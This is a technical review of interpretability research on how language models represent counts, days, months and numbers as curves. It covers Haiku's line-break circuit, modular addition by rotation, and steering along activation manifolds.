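A single boundary head's output is ambiguous because it rises to a peak and then falls. One head, for example, produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Haiku resolves this ambiguity by using several heads in the same layer, usually about three, with different offsets.

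The first head's output varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters are left, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum is a curve in two dimensions with the values evenly spaced along it. Two principal components explain 92 per cent of its variance. The researchers suggest that this curve needs fewer dimensions than the character count because it covers a much smaller range, fewer than 40 characters.

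### Deciding whether the next word fits

The model still has to compare the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that, about nine-tenths of the way through the network, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, on curves that bend only moderately.

Suppose *i* characters are left and the next word needs *j*. If *a* and *b* are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and we ignore the slight bends, the activation contains *ia* + *jb*. A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, with weights *a* − *b*, gives *i* − *j*, and the word fits if this is at least zero. The boundary between words that fit and words that don't is therefore a plane. If both quantities were represented along the same direction, the activation would contain only *i* + *j*, and three characters left before an eight-character word would give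 the same sum as eight left before a three-character word.

The researchers fitted such a plane to average activations for 1 to 15 characters and tested it on ordinary activations. It separated breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that, given one token before a break and one that is not, it ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others from Haiku guessing the next word wrong.

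Individual dictionary features divide the same way. Some fire only when the likely next word is too long for the space left, and these make a line break more likely. Others fire when the word barely fits, and these make a break less likely.

This mechanism depends on one likely next word. A more general one would take the probability of every word that is too long and transfer it to the line break. Haiku does not appear to do this, because its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions for the same text without line breaks.

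### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers removed the leading principal components of the count from an early layer. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks, but its other predictions hardly changed. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect. A subspace can also contain unrelated features in superposition, but the researchers think this is less likely here because the count is active at almost every token.

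They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" passage. From the activations, they subtracted the average for 42 characters and added the average for some other count *c*:

*x*(new) = *x* − *μ*(42) + *μ*(*c*).

They did this in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens, and set the count at the earlier token six characters lower to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace changed whether Haiku predicted a line break. The same two experiments gave similar results on the two-dimensional curve for the number of characters left.

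Replacing one count with another is a more specific test than removing the subspace. Removal could impair line-breaking just by damaging the activation, whereas replacement changes the prediction in a direction known beforehand from the proposed mechanism.

### The "@@" illusion

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to construct a misleading input. They found that, in other kinds of text, some of the counting heads respond to the string "@@", which marks sections in git diffs (lists of the changes between two versions of a file). In a diff, a head that normally attends from one line break to the previous one may attend to "@@" instead, which makes sense if the count should start there.

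The researchers then inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between the line break and the "@@", and Haiku no longer made the correct prediction.

Most of the 180 two-character strings inserted in the same places lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. A few lowered it severely, mostly ones associated with code, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to reduce its probability more. This is a correlation, and code strings could also affect the prediction in other ways.

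The illusion also worked when the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter, unless the text after "@@" was longer than the other line. In that case Haiku chose the other line, as we would expect if it had started counting at the "@@".

### Count curves in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the same model. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the representation in seven open models. Most had a smooth curve shaped like a helix, but it was simpler than Haiku's, with 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in three dimensions. GPT-2 had the least orderly curve, and the largest GPT-2 model predicted only 20 per cent of line breaks correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the smaller Pythia 410M. T-Tech attributes the gap to training data but did not test this explanation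 directly.

Straight-line probes recovered the count less accurately than in Haiku, with an *R*² between 0.36 and 0.87. These figures depend on the details of the measurement. For the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, T-Tech obtained 0.79, while *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.86.

Todd and colleagues also intervened on the Llama curve. With 150-character lines, the model's line breaks were off by 7.6 characters on average. Removing the three leading components increased the average error to 22.5 characters, while removing a random subspace had almost no effect.

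The researchers then trained a small set of added weights to move the activations towards a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. Across widths up to 300 characters, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the text reduced the error to 4.6.

Most of the improvement did not depend on the helix. When the training target was only the position along a straight line, the error still fell to between 7.9 and 8.4 characters. That target fixed one direction and left the rest of Llama's curve in place, so the result does not show that a straight line would be enough for the model.

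Copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed other directions that later layers use. This is another reason not to assume that the network relies on the same directions from which a probe can read a count.

The turning mechanism also appears in a second model. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences with a given length in words and a given final word. Three attention heads in one layer responded more strongly as the end of the sentence approached, each peaking at a different stage.

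The researchers next gave the model random strings of equal length. The keys contained the length of the earlier strings, the queries contained the position in the current string, and each set formed a curve. In two of the heads, the curves lined up so that the query at each position was most similar to the key for the same length. In the third, it was most similar to the key for a somewhat greater length, as in Haiku's boundary heads. The similarities also showed ringing.

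Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether the stored length affects the model's predictions by copying all the activations at the closing marks from a passage with short strings into one with long strings. The model then predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. This confirms where the model stores the length, but because they replaced all the activations, it does not isolate the curve's effect.

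In a search of ordinary text and chats, the heads' characteristic output appeared near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells. The mechanism is therefore not specific to line-breaking or to Haiku, although two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study.

### How the researchers found the circuit

Before they found the curve, Gurnee and colleagues looked for Haiku's counting mechanism using only probes and changes to activations, and made little progress. They had trained linear probes for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They also had not expected the model to store the line width only at line breaks.

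The researchers worked out where to look by using dictionary features and a method for tracing which features influence which. Even then, dozens of features seemed only vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only after the researchers plotted each one against character counts in the artificially wrapped text.

That step was possible because a program can label every token with its exact character count. The 150 averages, the probes and the replacement experiment all depend on these labels. For a concept such as political bias or sarcasm, no program can label each token with the correct value, and a researcher may not know how many values the concept has. The researchers describe their result as an existence proof rather than a general recipe, and call for methods that find such curves without labels.

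The study also leaves parts of the line-breaking computation unexplained, including how Haiku handles uncertainty in its own count, documents whose line width changes, and next words of several tokens.

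## Whether models use the circle of days and months to calculate

Claude 3.5 Haiku compares two character counts by rotating one curve until it lines up with another. A model could answer "What month is five months after August?" in a similar way, by rotating 150 degrees around the circle of months. But a model can have the circle without being able to do the calculation. Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months in GPT-2, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 such questions about weekdays and 10 of 144 about months, about as many as it would by guessing.

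### Addition by rotation in small networks

The idea that networks add by rotation comes from small networks trained on nothing but modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as months do after December. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm from its weights. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Since it stores coordinates rather than angles, it has to use two trigonometric identities:

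cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

sin(*α* + *β*) = sin *α* cos *β* + cos *α* sin *β*

On a circle of twelve months, August is at 240 degrees and five months is a turn of 150 degrees. The coordinates of August are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of the turn are (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give

cos(240° + 150°) = (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(0.5) = 0.87

sin(240° + 150°) = (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(0.5) = 0.5

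These are the coordinates of the point at 30 degrees, which represents January. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point, so January scores 1, and December and February each score 0.87.

If the network placed all 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than the next-best answer. The network instead uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. A wrong answer can be close to the right one on some of these circles but not on all five. If the circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6. Numbers that are close in value can be far apart on these circles. For example, 1 and 2 are 45 degrees apart on one circle and 166 degrees apart on another.

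The evidence for this algorithm is strong. For one of the circles, the network's feed-forward block produces a quantity close to 44.6 cos *α* cos *β* − 43.6 sin *α* sin *β*, which is almost exactly a multiple of the first identity. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the ten directions that carry the five sums made the network do worse than uniform guessing, while keeping only those directions halved its error. In this network, distance around the circles is part of the computation, because it determines the score of every answer.

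### The same circle with a different algorithm

A network can also add on a circle without rotation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the rotation method the clock algorithm and describes an alternative, the pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two inputs.

On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 5 is at 195 degrees. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is at 15 degrees, directly across the centre. Both pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and the midpoint of every other pair with that sum lies on the same line through the centre. The network only has to identify this line to find the answer, which it can do with absolute values instead of the products in the identities.

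The weakness of this method is that the midpoint moves towards the centre as the inputs move apart. If *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers, the score for answer *c* is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The clock algorithm's score has only the second factor, so it does not depend on how far apart the two added numbers are. The pizza score falls as the numbers get further apart on the clock face. When the right answer is 1, the pizza score is 0.97 for 7 + 6, 0.71 for 8 + 5 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is 0 for opposite numbers, such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines meet.

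Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and found both algorithms. In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores from each of three circles, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. One circle alone gave 33 per cent accuracy and three gave 91 per cent, as we would expect if each circle compensates for the input pairs on which the others are weak. A standard transformer with working attention behaved like the clock algorithm. Both networks had nearly perfect circles, so we could not have told them apart by plotting their embeddings.

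A network doesn't need a circle to do modular addition. Among one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, 34 per cent had circular embeddings by the researchers' strict criterion. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Others had embeddings along a line or a more complicated curve.

### Replacing the day in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B

Engels and colleagues tested whether large language models use the circle to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Both models did badly on the same problems phrased as explicit modular arithmetic.

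The researchers took the activations at the day or month word, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear probe that mapped each day to its place on a perfect circle. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. If the model relied on information outside the plane, moving the activation to the new day's place should have had little effect.

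They measured the result in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. In the early layers, changing the position on the circle worked almost as well as copying in the whole activation from a question about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the answer for the new day scored 2.58 logits above the original answer on average, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. The difference was 2.01 when they used the plane they had found by clustering sparse autoencoder directions.

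They also placed the activation at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

These results show that position on the circle affects the answer, and that two coordinates are enough for later layers to identify the day in the question. They don't show that the model adds by moving around the circle, because the interventions would have worked just as well if later layers matched the angle to the nearest of the seven days and then calculated by some other method.

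Of Mistral's 37 wrong answers, 30 named the day or month just before the correct one. Turning slightly too little around the circle could cause this, but so could ordinary addition that came out one too small, so these mistakes don't show whether the model uses the circle to calculate.

Engels and colleagues found that interventions on the circle stopped working once the model had copied the day to the last token, around layers 15 to 17. Feed-forward blocks at that token then compute the answer, so the interventions changed an input to the calculation rather than the calculation itself.

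### Numbers on circles of two, five, ten and a hundred

Language models also represent ordinary numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the activation for a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number's position on the circle of ten gives its last digit, and its position on the circle of two gives whether it is odd or even.

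To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then replaced the activation at the changed number with the fitted helix point for the original number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer, using the layer where each method worked best.

| Replacement | Rise in the logit of the original answer |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
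| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix, which has nine coordinates, did better than nine principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. GPT-J therefore probably uses these particular circles for addition, though the principal components did better on three of five other arithmetic tasks.

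GPT-J adds two numbers in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. For 8 + 5, the angles on the circle of ten are 288 and 180 degrees, which add up to a full turn plus 108 degrees, the position of 3. The circle of a hundred puts the sum at 47 degrees, which distinguishes 13 from 3 or 23.

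Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that GPT-J turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, but they did not show exactly how, because they could not isolate the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer, and they suspect that this model also uses other methods.

GPT-J's mistakes are further evidence that distance on the circles matters. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46 per cent were 10 too low and 28 per cent were 10 too high. Numbers that differ by 10 are at the same place on the circles of two, five and ten, and only 36 degrees apart on the circle of a hundred. If all four circles had the same radius, 13 would be much closer to 23 than to 14. Failing to carry a digit could also cause errors of 10, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added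 up to more than ten.

Adding along a straight line instead of a circle would require extreme accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an *R*² of 0.997 and added positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

### Llama 3.1 8B adds months in base ten

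Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to calculate with months. To find the month five months after August, for example, it treats August as 8, adds 5 to get 13, and converts 13 to January. It does much the same for weekdays and hours.

They located the calculation with distributed alignment search. This method trains a small set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix *R*, so that swapping only the part of an activation along them changes the answer in a predicted way. If *h* is the activation in the original question and *h*′ is the activation in another question, the swap gives

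*h*(new) = *h* + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*′ − *R*ᵀ*h*).

For example, replacing the month in "two months after April" with the month from "six months after October" should change the answer from June to December. At the last token, just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, such swaps worked 93 per cent of the time for the starting month and 98 per cent for the number of months to add. Just after the block, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the whole answer worked 85 per cent of the time. This block therefore combines the two inputs, as it does for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

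The researchers then copied the answer part of the activation from month questions into prompts such as "*a* + *b* =". In over 60 per cent of cases, the model output the sum as it stood before wrapping around the twelve months, or that sum plus 100. The extra 100 may occur because sums of months never need a hundreds digit. Llama had often computed the right sum even when it got the month wrong. The activation copied from a question about twenty months after October, for instance, produced 30.

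This experiment is the strongest evidence against rotation around the circle of months. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, so they would be at the same point on a circle of twelve. But when their activations were copied from month questions into addition prompts, the model answered with different numbers. In the other direction, copying an activation from 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it answers month questions normally.

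Llama's accuracy also falls each time the sum passes the end of a cycle.

| Sum before wrapping | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Between one and two cycles | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| Between two and three cycles | 31% | 25% | 18% |

On a circle, the step from December to January is no harder than the step from January to February, so this pattern fits base-ten addition better. But it is weaker evidence than the copying experiment. With Engels and colleagues' wording, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 77 of the 78 month questions that went past December, so difficulty with wrapping depends on the model or the prompt.

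### Twenty-eight neurons that rotate on other circles

Llama still seems to add by combining angles, but on circles whose periods suit base ten. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums and found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Using the same probes, they also found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

They also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the block's neurons, whose outputs lie largely in the directions that carry the answer to ordinary sums. They chose these neurons using addition alone, then tested them on all four tasks. In these tests, the amount added was at most one full cycle.

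| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active in the block | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The neurons form groups, one for each period. Each neuron contributes an arrow in the plane of its group's circle, with a length that depends on the inputs, and the arrows add up to one that points at the answer. For a sum of 13, the arrows for the circle of five should add up to one that points to 216 degrees, the position of 3. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons that handle odd and even, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

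Each neuron in this block multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one of them through a smooth threshold. In the task about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one weighted sum that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. The trigonometric identities contain products of this kind. Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons compute the identities exactly, but they come closer to finding the missing multiplication than Kantamneni and Tegmark could in GPT-J.

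The researchers tested whether the angles affect the answer by setting the angle on each circle to match a chosen sum. On average, the model then gave the corresponding month. But they had to make the circles ten times as large as normal, and the method largely failed on some questions, such as three months after January. The angles in layer 18 influence the answer, but probably do not determine it alone.

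The account fits weekdays less well. When the researchers copied activations between weekday questions and addition, the results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, an offset they chose after seeing the data. In the experiment that set the angles, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0. The neuron test doesn't depend on either choice, so it is better evidence that Llama uses the same neurons for weekdays.

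### What the circle of months is still for

In Llama 3.1 8B, the circle of months is present before and after the addition, but not during it. Feucht and colleagues found it across layers at the starting month's word. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had computed the sum.

This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the circle at the word for the day or month, because moving August to September's position would change the 8 in the later sum to a 9. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer in layer 25 of Mistral 7B, after subtracting what the starting day and the number of days each explained on their own. That circle may also appear only after the calculation. No one has shown whether Mistral adds in base ten, and Feucht and colleagues warn against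 assuming that their mechanism extends to other models.

It is unclear how Llama converts August to 8 or the sum 13 to January, and Feucht and colleagues did not study the second conversion. Either one could depend on distances around the circle or work as a lookup table with one entry per month. The circle at the end might have no function of its own, since the vectors for month names already form a ring for statistical reasons.

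In all of these experiments on months, the model had to count forward. It might use the circle differently to count back from July or to find how many months separate July from September. Distance around the circle would be most directly useful for the second task, but Feucht and colleagues left both for future work.

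## Which distance predicts behaviour when activations are changed

Researchers can test whether distances between activations affect a model's answers by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. The shortest path between two activations depends on the metric. From Monday to Thursday, it cuts across the inside of the circle of days under straight-line distance, but follows the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday under on-manifold distance. If on-manifold distance predicts behaviour better, moving an activation along the circle should shift the model's predictions steadily through the days in between, while moving it straight across should produce predictions that the model does not normally make.

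### A curve through activations and a curve through outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and collected the activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged them over all questions with the same correct answer, which gave seven points for the weekdays and 91 for the ages. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through these averages in the first 64 principal components.

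They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. An output here is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The Hellinger distance between two such lists *p* and *q* is

*d*(*p*, *q*) = √(½ Σ (√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)²).

It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that do not overlap. The weekday outputs also form a loop, because Llama gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to that day's neighbours.

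Suppose the model always gives the right day a probability of 0.8 and each neighbour 0.1.

| Days apart | Direct Hellinger distance | Total of the one-day steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.98 |

The direct distance is almost the same for a gap of three days as for a gap of two, while the total keeps growing. Wurgaft and colleagues measured behavioural distance along the output curve, which corresponds to the total. They correlated it with two distances between activations.

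| Task | On-manifold distance | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric. This claim differs from the isometry theorem of Modell and colleagues, which relates activations to the concept instead of to the model's outputs.

The highest correlations are partly due to both curves passing through the same values in the same order, which makes both distances grow with the number of steps between two values. If the 91 ages were spaced randomly and independently on each curve, with steps that varied by half their average length, the two sets of distances would still have a correlation of about 0.99. The comparison also favours on-manifold distance because the target is length along the output curve. Straight-line distance might better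 predict the direct Hellinger distance, which levels off for values that are far apart.

### Steering along the curve and across it

Steering is a stronger test because it shows how the model responds to each path. For each pair of values, Wurgaft and colleagues set the activation to 50 points along the curve and 50 points along the straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. They call these jumps "teleportation". Unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day near the middle of some straight lines.

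A plain circle would probably not cause such jumps. Suppose the later layers score each month by the dot product of the activation with that month's vector. Halfway along the straight line from January to May on a plain circle, March scores 0.50, February and April 0.43, and January and May 0.25. The top-scoring month still changes in calendar order along the line, though the scores are lower than on the circle. In the five-dimensional embedding from the section on ripples, January and May each score 0.42 at the halfway point and March scores 0.27, so the top answer switches directly from January to May. Teleportation therefore suggests that the curve bends through extra dimensions and that those dimensions affect the output.

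To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers found the nearest point *q* on the output curve for each output *p* and computed the Bhattacharyya distance between them, −log Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ), which is 0 when the two match and grows as their overlap shrinks. Summed over the path, this distance was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line for weekdays, and 5.21 and 13.49 for ages. On average across the four tasks, the total was 2.8 times as large along the straight line.

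Part of this difference may come from how much of the activation was replaced, rather than from the path. Steering along the curve replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, whereas steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation, which also erased any other information it held about the prompt. Between two days, the output curve is itself an interpolation, so an output close to it may not be one the model ever produces without steering.

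### Measuring activations by their effect on outputs

A pullback metric measures a change in activations by the change it causes in the outputs. Let *F* be the function that takes an activation to the square roots of the output probabilities, and let *J* be its Jacobian, the table of its derivatives. A small change *v* in the activation changes *F* by about *Jv*, so the metric gives *v* a squared length of

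|*Jv*|² = *v*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jv*.

If a small step in one direction changes the outputs 30 times as much as an equal step in another, the first counts as 30 times as long. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but the eight probabilities in the weekday task add up to 1, so only seven can vary independently. At any point, at least 4,089 independent directions therefore have zero length. Wurgaft and colleagues add a small amount of ordinary distance so that every movement has some length.

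They describe steering along the activation curve with another metric, which makes distances longer where activations are rare. On a circle, the arc between opposite points is ordinarily 1.57 times as long as the straight line, so the arc becomes the shorter path once the metric stretches distances off the circle by more than 1.57 times as much as distances along it. In practice, they fitted the spline without estimating how common activations are between the averages. Weekday activations form the seven separate clusters that Gupta and colleagues found, so a metric based on actual density would also lengthen the arcs between neighbouring days.

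Wurgaft and colleagues used the pullback metric to run the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs, starting from the straight line between two averages. The search moved towards the activation curve. The resulting path had an *R*² with that curve of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. For ages it was 0.47, compared with 0.24.

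The agreement is real but incomplete. The *R*² ignores any drift in directions that the activation curve does not use. For months, letters and ages, the researchers also had to penalise unusually long or short vectors, because the search could otherwise use them as a shortcut to the right outputs. Different activations can evidently produce the same predictions, so the outputs alone do not determine a single curve.

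The order of the days also came from the chosen output path, not from the pullback metric. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the path that blends Monday's output directly into Thursday's is about half as long as the path through Tuesday and Wednesday. The shortest path under the pullback of ordinary Hellinger distance would therefore skip Tuesday and Wednesday. Getting the calendar order also requires restricting the path to outputs that resemble the model's usual ones.

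*FishBack* (2026) derives a pullback metric for steering in closed form from the model. It points out that Wurgaft and colleagues obtain their geometry from data, which does not guarantee that the resulting path is the best one.

### Words on a grid and a car on a hill

The training text could explain the circle of weekdays, but Wurgaft and colleagues also studied arrangements that could not have come from that text. They assigned arbitrary nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a sequence of 2,048 words produced by a random walk between neighbouring points. The model's activations came to reflect the grid. Distances along the manifold in activations had a correlation of 0.99 with those in outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances in activations. On a 9 × 9 cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

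Steering along one coordinate of the grid's surface changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged. Steering in a straight line made the prediction jump between the endpoints. The researchers had supplied each word's position when they fitted the surface, but this did not guarantee the smooth response between those positions.

They found a second dimension for weekdays as well. Llama 3.1 70B gave less certain answers when questions added larger numbers, and the average activations for different ranges of numbers formed a stack of circles. Steering around any of the first three circles still moved the model's answers through the days in order, but the probabilities were more spread out on the circles for larger numbers.

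The video model is a network trained to predict the next frame of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. The activations for the car's position lie on a curve that nearly closes, because the network has similar activations when the car is at the wall at one end and at the goal at the other. On-manifold distance had a correlation of 0.996 with distance along the output curve, compared with only 0.06 for straight-line distance.

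The correlation of 0.996 is weak evidence about behaviour because both sides of the comparison came from the same activations. The researchers computed the "output" probabilities from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position. The predicted frames are better evidence. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars before the car suddenly jumped to its destination.

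Results from the video model also confirm that a pullback needs natural outputs as its target. When the target was the shortest path between two output distributions, with nothing keeping it near the output curve, the search found activations off the activation curve.

### Learning the metric from outputs

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) replace the fitted curve with a learned metric. They train an encoder, a small network that turns activations into shorter lists of numbers, so that the straight-line distance between two lists matches the Hellinger distance between the corresponding outputs. The length of a path is the total change in the encoder's lists along it. The method needs the names of the seven days, but not their order or a label for each prompt.

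For weekdays, they compared the learned metric with the exact pullback metric, computed through the remaining layers of Llama. The shortest paths under the two metrics differed by an average of 0.2 per cent of the distance between their endpoints, and they scored the same on every measure. Each exact path took about three minutes of GPU time, and each learned one took 30 seconds. However, both searches started from the same straight line, so the close match could also mean that neither path moved far from it.

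The table compares the learned path with the straight line and the spline on the same four tasks. The first three result columns show the Bhattacharyya distance from the output curve, where lower is better, and the last two show the final probability of the intended answer.

| Task | Distance, straight line | Distance, spline | Distance, learned path | Probability, straight line or spline | Probability, learned path |
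|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The straight line and the spline score almost the same here. Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues confined both paths to the same 64 components, which suggests that some of the spline's earlier advantage came from replacing less of the activation. But this experiment is a poor test of which path is better, because neither steered well. Even at the end of the weekday paths, the intended day was the top prediction only 29 per cent of the time.

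The learned path, by contrast, replaced all 4,096 dimensions. When Oozeer and colleagues trained 22 other encoders on the 64 components, none steered the model. They did not test the straight line or the spline in all 4,096 dimensions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the metric.

The learned path also skipped most values, passing through only 14 per cent of the ages between its endpoints, while the spline passed through 95 per cent. We would expect this from training on direct Hellinger distances. Outputs for ages 20 and 40 may overlap as little as those for 20 and 60, so the encoder cannot learn from these distances that 40 lies between 20 and 60.

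### Directions that leave the manifold

Straight-line steering moves a model away from its usual activations, and its behaviour on those activations does not determine how it behaves elsewhere. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by separating tangent directions, which run along a manifold, from normal directions, which leave it at right angles.

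The same separation distinguishes two kinds of feature. If a feature has a single direction, its activation vector lies along a ray and is tangent to it. If a feature lies on a circle centred on the origin, the vector to any point on the circle is normal to it. Keeping only the tangent part of an activation should therefore preserve the single-direction feature and remove the circular one.

Mackey and colleagues tested this in a small network with 16-dimensional activations. It learned to add numbers modulo 53, using two circles, and to reconstruct a sparse list of eight numbers. When they kept only the tangent part, reconstruction remained nearly perfect but addition fell to chance. Keeping only the normal part preserved addition but badly damaged reconstruction. Results were mixed in language models answering arithmetic questions. Keeping only the normal part made intermediate results easier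 to read from OLMo 2 7B, but removing either part made them harder to read from Llama 3.2 3B.

Their main theorem concerns what a network does away from the manifold. If two smooth functions give the same outputs everywhere on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, their average responses to normal directions can still differ by any linear map that is zero on directions tangent to the manifold at almost every point.

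For example, take a circle of radius 1, and let *r* be the distance from its centre. Adding *c*(*r*² − 1) to one of the outputs changes nothing on the circle, where *r* = 1, but it changes that output's response to a small outward step by about 2*c* times the size of the step. Since *c* can be any number, the outputs on the circle don't determine this response.

For steering, this means the pullback length of the curve depends only on the outputs along it, while the length of a shortcut across the middle depends on outputs away from the curve. Two models could answer every ordinary question identically and still respond differently to activations on the straight line from Monday to Thursday. Teleportation therefore reflects how Llama behaves on unfamiliar activations, and another model with the same curve might not show it.

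The theorem covers smooth functions in general and does not guarantee that a given network can realise every such change. Mackey and colleagues also stress that training constrains what real networks do off the manifold. They studied the J-lens, which uses the average Jacobian to the last layer to estimate which words an activation makes more likely. The J-lens became much less accurate when they restricted it to tangent directions, so the network's response to normal directions carries useful information in practice.

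### What the late layer and the supplied order contribute

Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 so that the model would have finished computing the answer. Only a few layers then separate the activations from the predictions, so a smooth path between the average activations for Monday and Tuesday will tend to shift probability smoothly from one day to the other, whether or not the points between them represent anything in the model.

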